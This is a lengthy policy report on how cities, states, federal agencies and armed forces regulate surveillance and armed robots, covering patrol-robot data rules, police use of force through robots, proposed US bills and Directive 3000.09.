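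According to *N.C. City Sets Strict Limits on Police Drones, Cameras and Surveillance Data* (2026), the city's rules govern drones, body cameras, artificial intelligence and data sharing. That list does not name ground robots, but the council must review all surveillance contracts, which would presumably include a K5 lease. The council must also approve any new plate readers. A robot bought for bomb disposal might escape review, because the city might regard it as explosives equipment despite its cameras. The rules bind only the city, and they are a resolution, which is usually easier to change than an ordinance.

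Other cities use clearer wording. The City of Detroit (2024) covers any "system, device, or vehicle" that carries surveillance equipment, which plainly includes a robot. The American Civil Liberties Union's model law, *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), uses the same phrase. The City of Bloomington's *Resolution 2026-04* (2026) defines plate readers to include "any fixed, mobile, or portable camera system". In March 2026, by contrast, Berkeley officials asked the council to approve separate policies for drones, fixed cameras and "Community Video Streams", as an agenda report from the City of Berkeley (2026) shows. A police ground robot fits none of these categories well and would probably need its own policy.

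More cities are adopting rules of this kind. In November 2026, Anchorage approved an ordinance that covers drones, AI programs and other tools (*Anchorage Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance*, 2026), and Alexandria, Virginia, was moving towards one (Yurrita, *Alexandria leaders moves forward with new rules for oversight of police surveillance*, 2026).

New York's experience suggests that broad wording is not enough. A 2020 law requires the city's police to publish a draft policy for comment at least 90 days before they use a new surveillance technology. The New York City Department of Investigation found that the police published no new policy for either the K5 or their robot dogs. The investigators accepted the police's decision to add the K5 to an existing policy on "situational awareness cameras", but criticised the lack of safety information. The police said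 that the same policy already covered the robot dogs, but it did not mention those robots' thermal cameras or laser scanner, or whether the police would keep the 3D data. A better rule would require a fresh review whenever the police add a new kind of sensor, even to a robot they already own.

### Border patrol robots

Local ordinances do not bind federal agencies. US Customs and Border Protection has tested robot dogs on the south-western border. An undated policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection*, found that no federal regulation governed how the agency could use uncrewed vehicles. That still appears to be true in December 2026.

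The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records about citizens and permanent residents, and a 2002 law requires privacy impact assessments for many new systems that collect personal information. These general laws apply to patrol robots, but neither determines where a robot may patrol or how many days its video is kept. Federal law also lets border officers patrol private land, but not homes, within 25 miles of the border without a warrant. If that power extends to their robots, a robot could film the same ranch every night without a warrant.

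In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that robots stay at least two feet from people and signal when an officer connects to a live conversation. It also proposes that a committee including border residents review new surveillance capabilities. These ideas are sensible, but most of the proposed rules concern force and physical contact. None of the rules limits video storage or face matching, so U.S. Customs and Border Protection could adopt them all and still keep its recordings indefinitely.

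### One recording, from guard company to police

In Austin, Texas, the guard company CTX Patrol uses Daxbot robots on commercial lots. Remote operators watch the video and can call 911 if they confirm a threat, according to Daxbot's *AI-powered security robots patrolling Austin neighborhoods* (2025), a summary of a local television report. Daxbot's *CTX Security Robots* adds that the robots stream 360-degree video and record time-stamped footage when needed. Suppose a robot films a man trying car doors, and the recording reaches the police.

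| Step | In Austin | If it happened in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| The robot films the man on private land | No Fourth Amendment limit. Texas requires consent for commercial face scans | GDPR |
| The operator calls the police | No specific rule | GDPR, which allows reports of suspected crimes |
| The company stores the video | No general time limit | GDPR, no longer than necessary |
| The company volunteers a copy | Fourth Amendment allows it | GDPR, with a lawful basis |
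| The police demand a copy | Subpoena or warrant | National criminal procedure |
| The police search it for faces | City policy | Police data directive, and the AI Act from December 2027 |
| The police share it with another agency | City rules on data sharing | Police data directive |

Austin's city council approved a surveillance law on 23 April 2026, according to GovTech. The City of Austin's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), the February resolution that set out what the law should contain, covers only city departments. It calls for council approval before a department agrees with an outside party to acquire or use surveillance data. A standing arrangement to receive CTX Patrol's video would therefore need a vote, but a single recording that the company volunteers probably would not. The ACLU model law also bans city contracts to obtain private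 surveillance data in exchange for money or anything else of value, but that ban would not cover a recording the company gives for free.

If businesses routinely share robot recordings with the police, a department could end up with regular access to a private fleet that it would have needed approval to buy. Uncrewed Systems' *Knightscope K5 robot* describes an interface from which clients can download video files as evidence, so sharing takes little effort. A business should still be able to report a theft without waiting for a council vote, so cities could require approval only once the police have accepted a certain number of recordings from the same company in a year.

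### Do patrol robots reduce crime?

The case for all this recording depends on whether the robots work, and the evidence that they do is weak. Knightscope claims that crime reports fell 46% in Huntington Park, but the figure is unchecked and means little without the underlying counts. A drop from 13 reports to 7, for example, would be a 46% fall, and with so few reports, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

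New York's trial was not encouraging. According to Governing, observers rarely saw the K5 in the Times Square subway station away from its charging pad or without a human escort, and the station already had cameras. The police retired the robot after the pilot ended in February 2024. The Austin robot did alert its operators to an armed trespasser at the apartment complex next door, but one success does not show how often it helps.

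A 2019 review of four decades of CCTV evaluations, by Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Thomas, found that crime fell by about 13% where cameras were installed, compared with similar places without them. The effect was strongest in car parks, where many patrol robots work. A robot might well deter some thefts there, but its owner should ask whether it deters more than fixed cameras would for the same money. A company with several similar sites could find out by moving the robot between them at random and comparing the number of crimes.

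Privacy advocates object to how patrol robots flag people as well as to what they record. Guariglia (2021), in *Police Robots Are Not a Selfie Opportunity, They're a Privacy Disaster*, argues that a robot that decides who looks suspicious and then calls the police can endanger that person, because encounters with armed officers sometimes turn deadly. Having a human operator check each alert reduces this risk only if the operator has time to look properly. The Policing Project, which favours regulating police robots, wants departments to tell the public where they send patrol robots and why, partly so that residents can see whether some neighbourhoods get robots while others get human officers.

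Much of the data that worries critics does little to deter crime. A visible robot with a live camera may scare off a car thief, but a log of every phone within 100 metres won't. A guard company could turn off the phone scanning and delete uneventful video after three days without losing much deterrence, since a thief can't tell how long the robot keeps its recordings.

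## When may the police use force through a robot?

American police may use force through a robot in roughly the same circumstances as they may use it in person, because the constitutional test is the same for every weapon and few statutes deal with armed ground robots. But officers often justify deadly force by the danger to themselves, and an officer who steers a robot from behind a wall is in much less danger. Danger to other people can still justify force, so the legal question is hardest when nobody else is nearby.

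### The legal test

In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment requires police force to be "objectively reasonable". Courts judge the force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. They consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether the person was resisting or trying to escape. Under *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), police may use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect only if they have good reason to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury.

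This test does not require officers to choose the least harmful option, and courts make allowances for decisions that officers take in seconds. Some states are stricter. California law generally allows deadly force only when an officer reasonably believes it is necessary. Under that law, a threat is "imminent" only if the person has the ability, opportunity and apparent intent to kill or seriously injure someone immediately, so fear of what the person might do later is not enough.

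The United Nations' Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990) are stricter still, allowing police to use firearms with intent to kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The principles are not a treaty, but the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK and all EU states, similarly requires lethal force to be "absolutely necessary". In *McCann* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that British soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot three IRA members in Gibraltar. It still found a violation, by ten votes to nine, partly because the authorities had planned the operation badly. A European court could therefore examine a police force's decision to send an armed robot as well as the decision to fire.

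These rules apply even when no officer is holding the weapon. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), police blocked a road with a lorry, and a fleeing driver crashed into it and died. The Supreme Court held that this was a "seizure" under the Fourth Amendment because the police stopped the driver by the means they intended. By the same reasoning, if a police robot pins a suspect as planned, the police have seized the suspect, even if no one was steering the robot. If the robot runs over a bystander by mistake, that is probably not a seizure, so the bystander would normally have to rely on ordinary accident law.

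### Imminent threats when the officer is elsewhere

Suppose an armed man barricades himself in a house and the police send in a robot with a gun. An officer on the street steers the robot and fires the gun. If the man is about to shoot a hostage, the law treats the robot's shot much like a police sniper's. If he is alone and aims at the robot, he threatens only city property, and killing him to protect it would almost certainly be unreasonable, even if the robot cost as much as Seattle's $360,000 robot dog.

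What the police may do is less clear if the suspect is alone and quiet but has already shot several people. They could argue that he threatens whoever eventually has to go in and arrest him. But the robot lets them wait, watch him through its camera and keep talking. An American court might still find deadly force reasonable, because *Graham* does not require officers to exhaust the alternatives. It would be much harder to call the killing "strictly unavoidable" while the police could safely wait.

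The usual reason for deferring to officers is also weaker here, because a remote operator who is not in danger can often take a minute to think. Some lower courts had looked only at the moment of threat, but in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) the Supreme Court rejected that rule and told them to consider all the circumstances. Those circumstances could include an earlier decision to arm a robot instead of sending it in with a telephone.

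However, the operator sees less than an officer in the room. With the half-second link delay used earlier for a patrol robot, a bystander running at four metres per second moves at least two metres before a command takes effect. The operator may also be unable to hear a suspect surrender or see who is behind a door. Isaacs and colleagues raise the possibility of extending the laws on officers' conduct to police robots. This would be a sensible start, but those laws would need changes because the operator is safer than an officer on the scene and has a poorer view.

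Private guards have even less legal authority to use force than the police. They generally have the same rights of self-defence and defence of others as anyone else, and a guard in a distant control room does not need to defend himself. American courts have long refused to let owners protect empty buildings with deadly devices. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone who opened a bedroom door in their unoccupied farmhouse. The same rule would probably apply to a security robot that shot trespassers automatically.

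### Dallas, 2016

On 7 July 2016, a gunman shot police officers at a protest march in Dallas, killing five. Officers cornered him in a college building and negotiated for hours. When the talks broke down, they put about a pound of plastic explosive on the arm of a wheeled bomb-disposal robot, steered it towards him and detonated the charge, killing him. The ACLU of Florida called it the first and only use of deadly force by robot in the United States, and the Policing Project knew of no later case of American police killing someone this way.

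The robot's autonomy played no part in the killing, because a person drove it and people decided when to set off the explosive. In law, it was closer to a tool that extends a person's reach than to an autonomous weapon.

In the police's defence, the gunman had just murdered five officers, was still armed and would probably have shot anyone who tried to arrest him. He also claimed to have planted bombs. But he was cornered, and the officers handling the robot were not exposed to his fire at that moment. The police might have waited longer or tried gas. A grand jury declined to charge the officers in 2018, so no criminal trial tested these arguments.

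Dallas also shows why it is hard to regulate armed robots by controlling what police buy. The department had bought an ordinary bomb-disposal robot, which officers turned into a weapon during the standoff. In 2022, police in Oakland, California, also wanted the option of loading live shotgun shells into a device that bomb squads use to disable explosives, but they dropped the idea.

### San Francisco and California's approval law

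The Oakland and San Francisco proposals became public because of AB 481, a 2021 California law. Before a local police force acquires or uses certain "military equipment", its elected governing body must approve, in a public meeting, a written policy that sets out the authorised uses of each type of equipment. The body must also decide that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and must review the policy every year.

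The list of equipment includes "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles", whether or not they carry weapons. The wording fits a bomb-disposal robot well, but it less clearly covers a patrol robot that drives itself, because nobody is piloting it. A city could settle the matter by including such robots in its policy anyway.

AB 481 regulates how a city decides whether its police may use force through a robot, but leaves the decision to the city. San Francisco's police had about a dozen working robots in 2022, none of them armed. A member of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, proposed adding a sentence to the equipment policy to ban the use of force by robot. The police struck it out and proposed to allow deadly force when a risk to life was imminent and outweighed any other option. They said they had no plans to fit the robots with guns but might use explosives,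 for instance against a violent suspect in a fortified building.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, campaigned against the proposal, warning of "mission creep", in which police acquire equipment for extreme cases and end up using it in ordinary ones. On 29 November the supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three, after adding a requirement that a senior officer authorise any use of deadly force by robot. A week later, after a public backlash, they reversed the decision and barred such force. The policy covered robots that officers steer, and none used force at any point.

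Because of the approval process, residents learned of the plan before the police could act on it. But the supervisors approved it the first time, so the process protects people only as far as elected officials are willing to refuse such requests. A California force that improvised as Dallas did would probably breach AB 481 unless its policy already allowed that use, and it would then have to explain the breach to the elected officials who approve its policy.

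### Bills in California, Massachusetts and Atlanta

Later proposals would ban some armed robots outright. They differ most in whether they restrict weapons or autonomy.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it restricts | Main exemptions | Would it have barred the Dallas explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 481 (in force) | Local police in California | Buying or using listed equipment without approval | None for emergencies | Only if the approved policy did not allow it |
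| AB 2681 (vetoed) | Anyone in California | Robots with weapons | No general one for police | Probably |
| H.5444 (pending) | Anyone in Massachusetts | Robots with lethal or less-lethal weapons | Military, bomb disposal, some destruction of property | Yes |
| HALT Act (apparently passed) | The city of Atlanta | Acquiring autonomous weapons and weaponised AI | Unclear | Probably not |

California's legislature unanimously passed AB 2681 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, quoted by Police Magazine, Newsom supported sensible limits but wanted police to still be able to use less-lethal force by robot, for example to make an armed, barricaded suspect come out. The magazine said this repeated the police lobby's argument almost word for word.

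Newsom's example is a fair objection to a complete ban, because using a robot to deliver gas may be safer for everyone than sending a team of officers to break down the door. But it justifies an exception for that tactic rather than a veto of the whole bill. The veto also left California without a statewide ban on lethal police robots, even though the usefulness of robots for delivering gas is no reason to allow lethal ones.

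The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* is the most detailed of these measures. It covers machines that move at a distance from their operator or supervisor, whether they respond to commands, sensor data or both, so whether a robot counts as autonomous does not matter. The bill defines a "weapon" as any device designed to threaten, injure, incapacitate or kill a person, including chemical irritants and projectiles such as rubber bullets. Anyone who knowingly makes, sells, possesses or operates an armed robot would face at least 18 months in custody, and a judge could not suspend the sentence.

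The bill exempts the US Department of Defense, the state's National Guard and defence contractors working within their contracts. It has no exemption for federal civilian agencies such as ICE, though the US Constitution limits a state's power to prosecute federal officers for doing their jobs. The attorney general could grant waivers for education, entertainment and research into preventing weaponisation.

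Under the bill, police could use an armed robot only to dispose of explosives or, when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to destroy property. They could use a robot to blow open a locked door and reach a hostage, but could not use it against the hostage-taker. They also could not use it to drive a suspect out with tear gas, a tactic that Newsom wanted to protect. The property exception could still cause disputes. If a robot blew a hole in a wall and killed the gunman on the other side, a court would have to decide whether the police meant only to destroy the wall.

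Another exception allows police to train and test, but it appears to contain a drafting error. It covers training for the uses in "clauses (ii) and (iii)", which are property destruction and the training exception itself, and omits bomb disposal, which is in clause (i). Under a literal reading, a bomb squad could not practise with an armed robot that it could use on a real bomb.

The bill also makes it a crime to use any robot, armed or not, to physically restrain someone, and this clause expressly covers people acting with official authority. An officer who used an unarmed robot to pin down a gunman could be committing an offence, as could a security guard who used a patrol robot to hold a shoplifter against a wall. But the bill has no general ban on injuring people with an unarmed robot. If an officer drove a heavy robot into a suspect without restraining them, only ordinary criminal and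 civil law might apply, because the robot is not "designed" to injure anyone.

Police would need a warrant to send an armed robot onto private property wherever an officer would need one. They would have to record each use in a quarterly public report. Anyone could sue over a violation, though police immunity from lawsuits may limit what a victim recovers.

The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 in May 2026. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reported that Representative Michael Day, who supported it, cited a Tennessee man caught preparing to bomb an energy substation with a drone and an Arizona teenager who had planned a drone attack on a pride parade. These cases help explain the ban on private armed drones, but they are not evidence about how police would use a robot.

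In July, the Senate added a version of the ban to a much larger economic development package and sent the package back to the House. The Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026), a press release, mentions a police exception for bombs but none for destroying property. The Senate's version may lack the property exception, or the press release may have left it out.

The package could still pass after the session's usual deadline of 31 July. Healy (2026) reported in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* that new rules let legislators hold formal votes after that date on bills negotiated by a joint committee of the two chambers. Both chambers must still approve any compromise, and neither held a roll-call vote in the last full week of November, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026). The robot ban does not appear to have become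 law by early December.

Atlanta's HALT Act (Human Authority over Lethal Technology) would stop the city's police from acquiring AI tools that can use lethal force without human oversight, according to *‘Robots with guns’* (Abusaid, 2026). Council member Liliana Bakhtiari proposed it in October 2026 after the US defence secretary announced an "autonomous warfare command". The police had no such tools, but Bakhtiari expected military technology to reach cities soon and promised that Atlanta would not have "robots with guns".

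The slogan is broader than that description. A robot whose gun an officer aims and fires has human oversight, so the measure might not cover it. WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026) describes a broader measure, under which the city could not buy or accept "weaponized AI systems". Bakhtiari told the station that this would ban drones with Tasers, which are neither designed to kill nor necessarily autonomous. Even this version restricts what the city acquires, so it would probably not stop officers from strapping explosives to a robot they already own.

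The council appears to have passed the measure on 19 October. *Atlanta City Council halts 'robots with guns,' endorses Starbucks boycott* (Ritchie, 2026) reported a heated session. The final wording will matter more than the vote, because preventing another case like the one in Dallas requires restricting armed robots that people control.

Other proposals differ over whether to cover the police. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* contrasted a New York bill aimed at civilians with a Montana bill that would also cover local police. Virginia already bans armed police drones, and North Dakota bans lethal weapons on police drones, but these laws cover only aircraft, not ground robots.

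### Should police robots carry weapons at all?

Supporters of arming police robots argue first that it could save officers' lives. If a gunman is shooting people and police can reach him only through a corridor he can fire down, sending a robot may save the officer who would otherwise go. The Office of Senator Jim Justice made the same case in 2026 for a federal trial of police drones with non-lethal devices. Supporters also say that keeping officers at a distance could save suspects, because officers who are not in danger may be able to use a Taser or gas instead of a gun.

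Unarmed robots already provide much of this protection, though. They can find the gunman, carry a phone to him and open doors while officers stay under cover. In 2016, the year of the Dallas killing, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to take a gun from a barricaded hostage-taker, according to Isaacs and colleagues. An unarmed robot will not always work, and it would be little help against someone shooting into a crowd. But there are probably few cases where a robot could reach the shooter in time and an officer with a rifle could not, because bomb-disposal robots are slow and shootings are often over in minutes.

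Supporters accept that such cases are rare and often say they have no present plan to arm robots, but they want to keep the option for an emergency. The history of SWAT teams gives some support to EFF's reply about mission creep. American police set up these teams mainly for snipers, hostage-takers and similar emergencies. When the American Civil Liberties Union examined more than 800 SWAT deployments in 2011 and 2012, it found that 79% were to execute search warrants and only 7% were for hostage, barricade or active-shooter incidents. A strict rule with public reports, like the one in H.5444, would make mission creep easier to notice, but someone would still have to act on the reports.

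Opponents also fear that officers will use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against a person in front of them. The Policing Project calls this "dehumanization". The opposite is also plausible, since an operator who is not frightened may be more patient. There is too little experience with armed police robots to know which is right. Researchers could test this in simulations by giving officers the same scenario in person and through a robot, and comparing how often they fire.

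The Policing Project wants a moratorium on both lethal and less-lethal force by robot. Police could not arm a robot against people, physically threaten anyone with one, or use one in a way reasonably likely to injure someone, which would include driving an unarmed robot into a suspect. A separate rule would bar robots from deliberately touching people or blocking their way without consent, except to rescue them or keep them away from a hazard.

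The group calls for a pause because it thinks American police are too weakly overseen to be trusted with the technology and that researchers know too little about its effects. It suggests that a task force could study products, safeguards and public opinion before anyone lifts the ban. It also argues that police would benefit from waiting, because one badly handled incident could turn the public against rescue robots as well.

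A task force cannot fix police oversight, so the first reason for the moratorium may persist and the moratorium could easily become permanent. The proposal also treats gas and bullets alike, although police already use robots to deliver gas. A long pause on lethal force through robots would do little harm if police have needed it only once. For less-lethal force, the harm depends on what officers do instead. If they throw the same gas through the window by hand, the ban exposes them to gunfire without protecting the suspect. A narrow exception for barricaded, armed suspects, with a senior officer's approval and a public report, seems better than either a complete ban or the freedom police have now.

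EFF would probably reject that exception. In June 2026, it called for rules that cover both drones and ground robots and forbid using them to cause any bodily harm, including with pepper spray, rubber bullets or Tasers. It also wants cities and states not to buy armed models. EFF considers San Francisco's ban inadequate because the ban covers only deadly force. Its warning about loopholes is useful, because a ban on armed "drones" would not cover robot dogs, and a ban on "lethal" weapons would not cover Tasers, even though they can kill.

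On 30 November, *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) renewed EFF's call for a ban, arguing that no laws protect Americans from police with armed drones and robots. That claim is too strong, given the Fourth Amendment, AB 481 and the state drone laws, but it is close to true for ground robots outside California, where a police chief can often arm one without asking anyone.

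### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible and to look into technical features that would make the robots harder to arm.

The pledge has some practical effect. Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its robots and says it will revoke the licence of anyone who does, so a police force that put a gun on its Spot would risk losing support for an expensive machine. But the penalty would come only afterwards, and a department facing a gunman might accept it.

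The pledge also has limited reach. No outside body enforces it, and the signatories said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. Ghost Robotics, which did not sign, has built a robot dog that carries a rifle and marketed it to the military. The maker of the robot used in Dallas did not sign either. Buyers can also ignore a manufacturer's wishes. In 2024, Chinese soldiers held exercises with rifle-carrying robot dogs that closely resembled Unitree's, and Unitree said it did not sell to the military.

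EFF concludes that whether American police arm their drones currently depends more on companies' ethics than on law. Companies can change their policies. The Taser maker Axon paused its plan for Taser-equipped drones in 2022 after a backlash, but an executive was discussing such drones again in 2026, according to WSB-TV. Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, said in 2026 that it was "ultimately misguided" for a technology company to ban customers from arming its products. Bry was speaking about the military, but Skydio also supplies many police forces.

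Bry has a point that a manufacturer is a poor substitute for a legislature. Some manufacturers seem to agree. Boston Dynamics and two industry groups testified for the Senate version of the Massachusetts bill in July 2025, according to the law firm Mintz's commentary *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*. They have a commercial motive, since robot dogs armed with rifles make unarmed ones harder to sell to hospitals and shopping centres. A law would also bind competitors that never signed the pledge.

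## What rules do armed forces set for their own ground robots?

Armies mostly write their own rules for robots because the safety laws and standards that apply to security companies usually exempt the military. The United States has published the most detailed rules. They require senior officials to approve most weapons that choose their own targets, but they do not ban such weapons or cover unarmed robots. In 2026 Congress tried to turn parts of these rules into law.

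### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 directive with the same title. An official quoted by the department called the new text "a clarification, not a major change". The 2023 directive still appears to be in force as of December 2026.

The directive classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself counts as autonomous even if someone watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find possible targets, track them, rank them and time the shot.

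A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a type of tank. So a robot that an operator sends to destroy the three tanks behind a barn is semi-autonomous, while one sent to destroy any tank in the valley is autonomous, even if both run the same recognition software.

Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", but the United States has argued in international talks that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a person need not approve every shot. On this view, a commander who switches on an anti-drone gun for an hour, knowing that no friendly aircraft are nearby, has exercised judgment over everything it shoots down.

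Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the ambiguity of the 2012 text. But according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the phrase has been a central part of the American position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been very significant. An engineer cannot test a robot against the word "appropriate", however, which leaves much to the officials who review the robot.

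The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get input from an operator. The weapon must give operators clear feedback and a clear way to switch functions on and off. Testing must be realistic, include an enemy who adapts, and check for unexpected behaviour.

It requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but sets no maximum error rate. It assigns an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

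### Three robots under the directive

A military ground robot might be a supply robot that drives itself to the front, a tracked robot whose machine gun a soldier aims and fires remotely, or a sentry robot that shoots intruders by itself.

| | Supply robot | Remotely fired gun | Self-firing sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Outside the directive | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Human-judgment and testing rules | No | Yes | Yes |
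| Legal review under the directive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approval by senior officials | No | No, if it has no autonomous mode | Twice |

**The supply robot** falls outside the directive, which excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. It could run over a soldier without breaching any rule in the document. An unarmed scout that sends data to a targeting network, like the British robots in Kenya, is harder to classify, because the network as a whole might count as a semi-autonomous weapon system.

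**The gun robot** must meet the design, testing and training rules, but it needs no senior approval as long as it has no mode in which it is intended to select targets itself. The department's purchasing guidance must require a written record of the decision on whether approval is needed, both before development and again before use, because a software update could later add a target-selecting mode to the same hardware.

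**The sentry** goes through the full process. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American officer. Before use, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that operators have adequate training and that lawyers have completed their review.

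The sentry would avoid this process if it shot only at attacking drones. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only "materiel" (broadly, equipment). A similar exemption covers weapons that protect other robots. Loading the sentry with rubber bullets would not exempt it, because the exemption for non-lethal force covers only non-kinetic force against equipment.

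A lorry speeding towards the gate is a less clear case, because it is equipment but has a driver. The 2012 directive's exemption for base defence expressly excluded "selecting humans as targets", and the 2023 wording does not settle whether a weapon that fires at an occupied vehicle is engaging only materiel. A robot that parks beside a road and explodes when a vehicle approaches is also hard to classify, because it behaves much like a mine and the directive does not apply to mines.

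The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals "in cases of urgent military need", but the weapon must still be tested and reviewed for legality. Under the defence act for 2026, the Pentagon must report waivers to Congress with a description of the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Legislators can then object, but their consent is not required.

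### Why a directive is weaker than a law

A deputy secretary signed Directive 3000.09, and a later deputy secretary could replace or cancel it without a vote in Congress. A statute stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not apply to the CIA, and that no government-wide policy covers autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control. A border agency that bought the self-firing sentry would not have to send it to the under secretary for policy.

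The main practical difference with a statute is that officials could not rewrite the rules themselves, and Congress could withhold money if they ignored them. A statute would not necessarily be easier to enforce in court. A civilian injured abroad would probably struggle to sue over a breach of an American weapons-testing law, and judges are reluctant to second-guess military decisions.

### The HALO Act and the 2027 defence bill

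Senator Adam Schiff introduced one of the most detailed proposals, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, on 8 June 2026. It would write much of the directive into law for weapons that use AI to generate, recommend or engage targets. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026) justifies the bill by citing an "urgent need" for guardrails on the department's use of AI.

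The bill goes further than the directive in several ways. It would require records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions. It would also end the exemption from senior review for weapons defending bases in densely populated areas, but not for weapons protecting other robots in those areas.

The HALO Act's rule on lost communications is its most important provision for ground robots. An armed robot that lost its link would be barred from selecting and engaging targets unless an authorised operator had already selected them. The 2012 directive had a narrower version of this rule for semi-autonomous weapons, but the 2023 text dropped it. Today, a gun robot designed to choose its own targets when jammed would count as autonomous and need senior approval, which would not be enough under the HALO Act. However, the bill also mentions "general classes" of targets that an operator has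 selected, so a manufacturer might argue that an operator who selected "tanks" before the link failed had satisfied the rule.

Other wording in the bill could also cause problems. The bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets by itself, whereas the directive uses "select and engage". A remotely fired gun that only highlights people on the operator's screen might therefore count as autonomous, even though the bill's own definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes identifying targets. The bill also makes a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and defines this person as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could be a general who is far away and unaware of the robot. A captain who knows the local conditions would be a better choice.

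The HALO Act had no cosponsors when PRIA's *HALO Act of 2026* summarised it. A bill like this usually has to be added to a larger one to become law. The annual defence authorisation bill is the obvious choice, because Congress passes one nearly every year.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules into its draft of that bill in June. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), most of the language came from a separate bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and parts came from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's draft would put the existing review process into law and require that operators can supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets, and the department would have to keep a central record of failures and near misses.

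The proposed ban described in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) is narrower than the headline suggests. The draft would prohibit lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive uses the same standard without defining it, so the self-firing sentry could still be legal. Liang reports that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

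The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May, would instead have ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09, adding requirements on approval, testing, human involvement and rapid re-checking. This would have let the department adapt the details, but also left it to decide how strict the requirements should be.

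The full House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December, negotiators from both chambers released a compromise text, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). The text would authorise about $1.14 trillion, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026), but it is not yet law. The June provisions will be binding only if they are in the version that Congress finally passes, so a contractor should not design a robot around them yet.

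### Britain, NATO, Ukraine and Russia

The UK's main policy is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Unlike the American directive, it covers AI throughout defence, including in unarmed machines. Each defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for AI and assess the ethical risks of its projects. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The software that steers an unarmed British supply robot around soldiers should therefore get some scrutiny.

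The UK opposes weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one. JSP 936 is also an internal policy that the ministry can change. Because it is about AI, it may not cover a robot sentry with a simple tripwire sensor, even though that sentry could be more dangerous than one with a good camera system.

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are political commitments, and NATO has no inspectors to enforce them. Allies could accept all six and still disagree about whether a sentry robot may fire by itself.

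Ukraine does not appear to have published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its Defence Ministry approves ground robots through a process called codification, which gives each model a stock number and lets the state buy it. The ministry simplified the process during the war so that new models could reach the front quickly. Units also receive equipment from volunteers and buy their own, so some robots probably arrive with less checking. Most of the robots are still remotely operated, largely because of the limits of current technology, and this may change as the technology improves.

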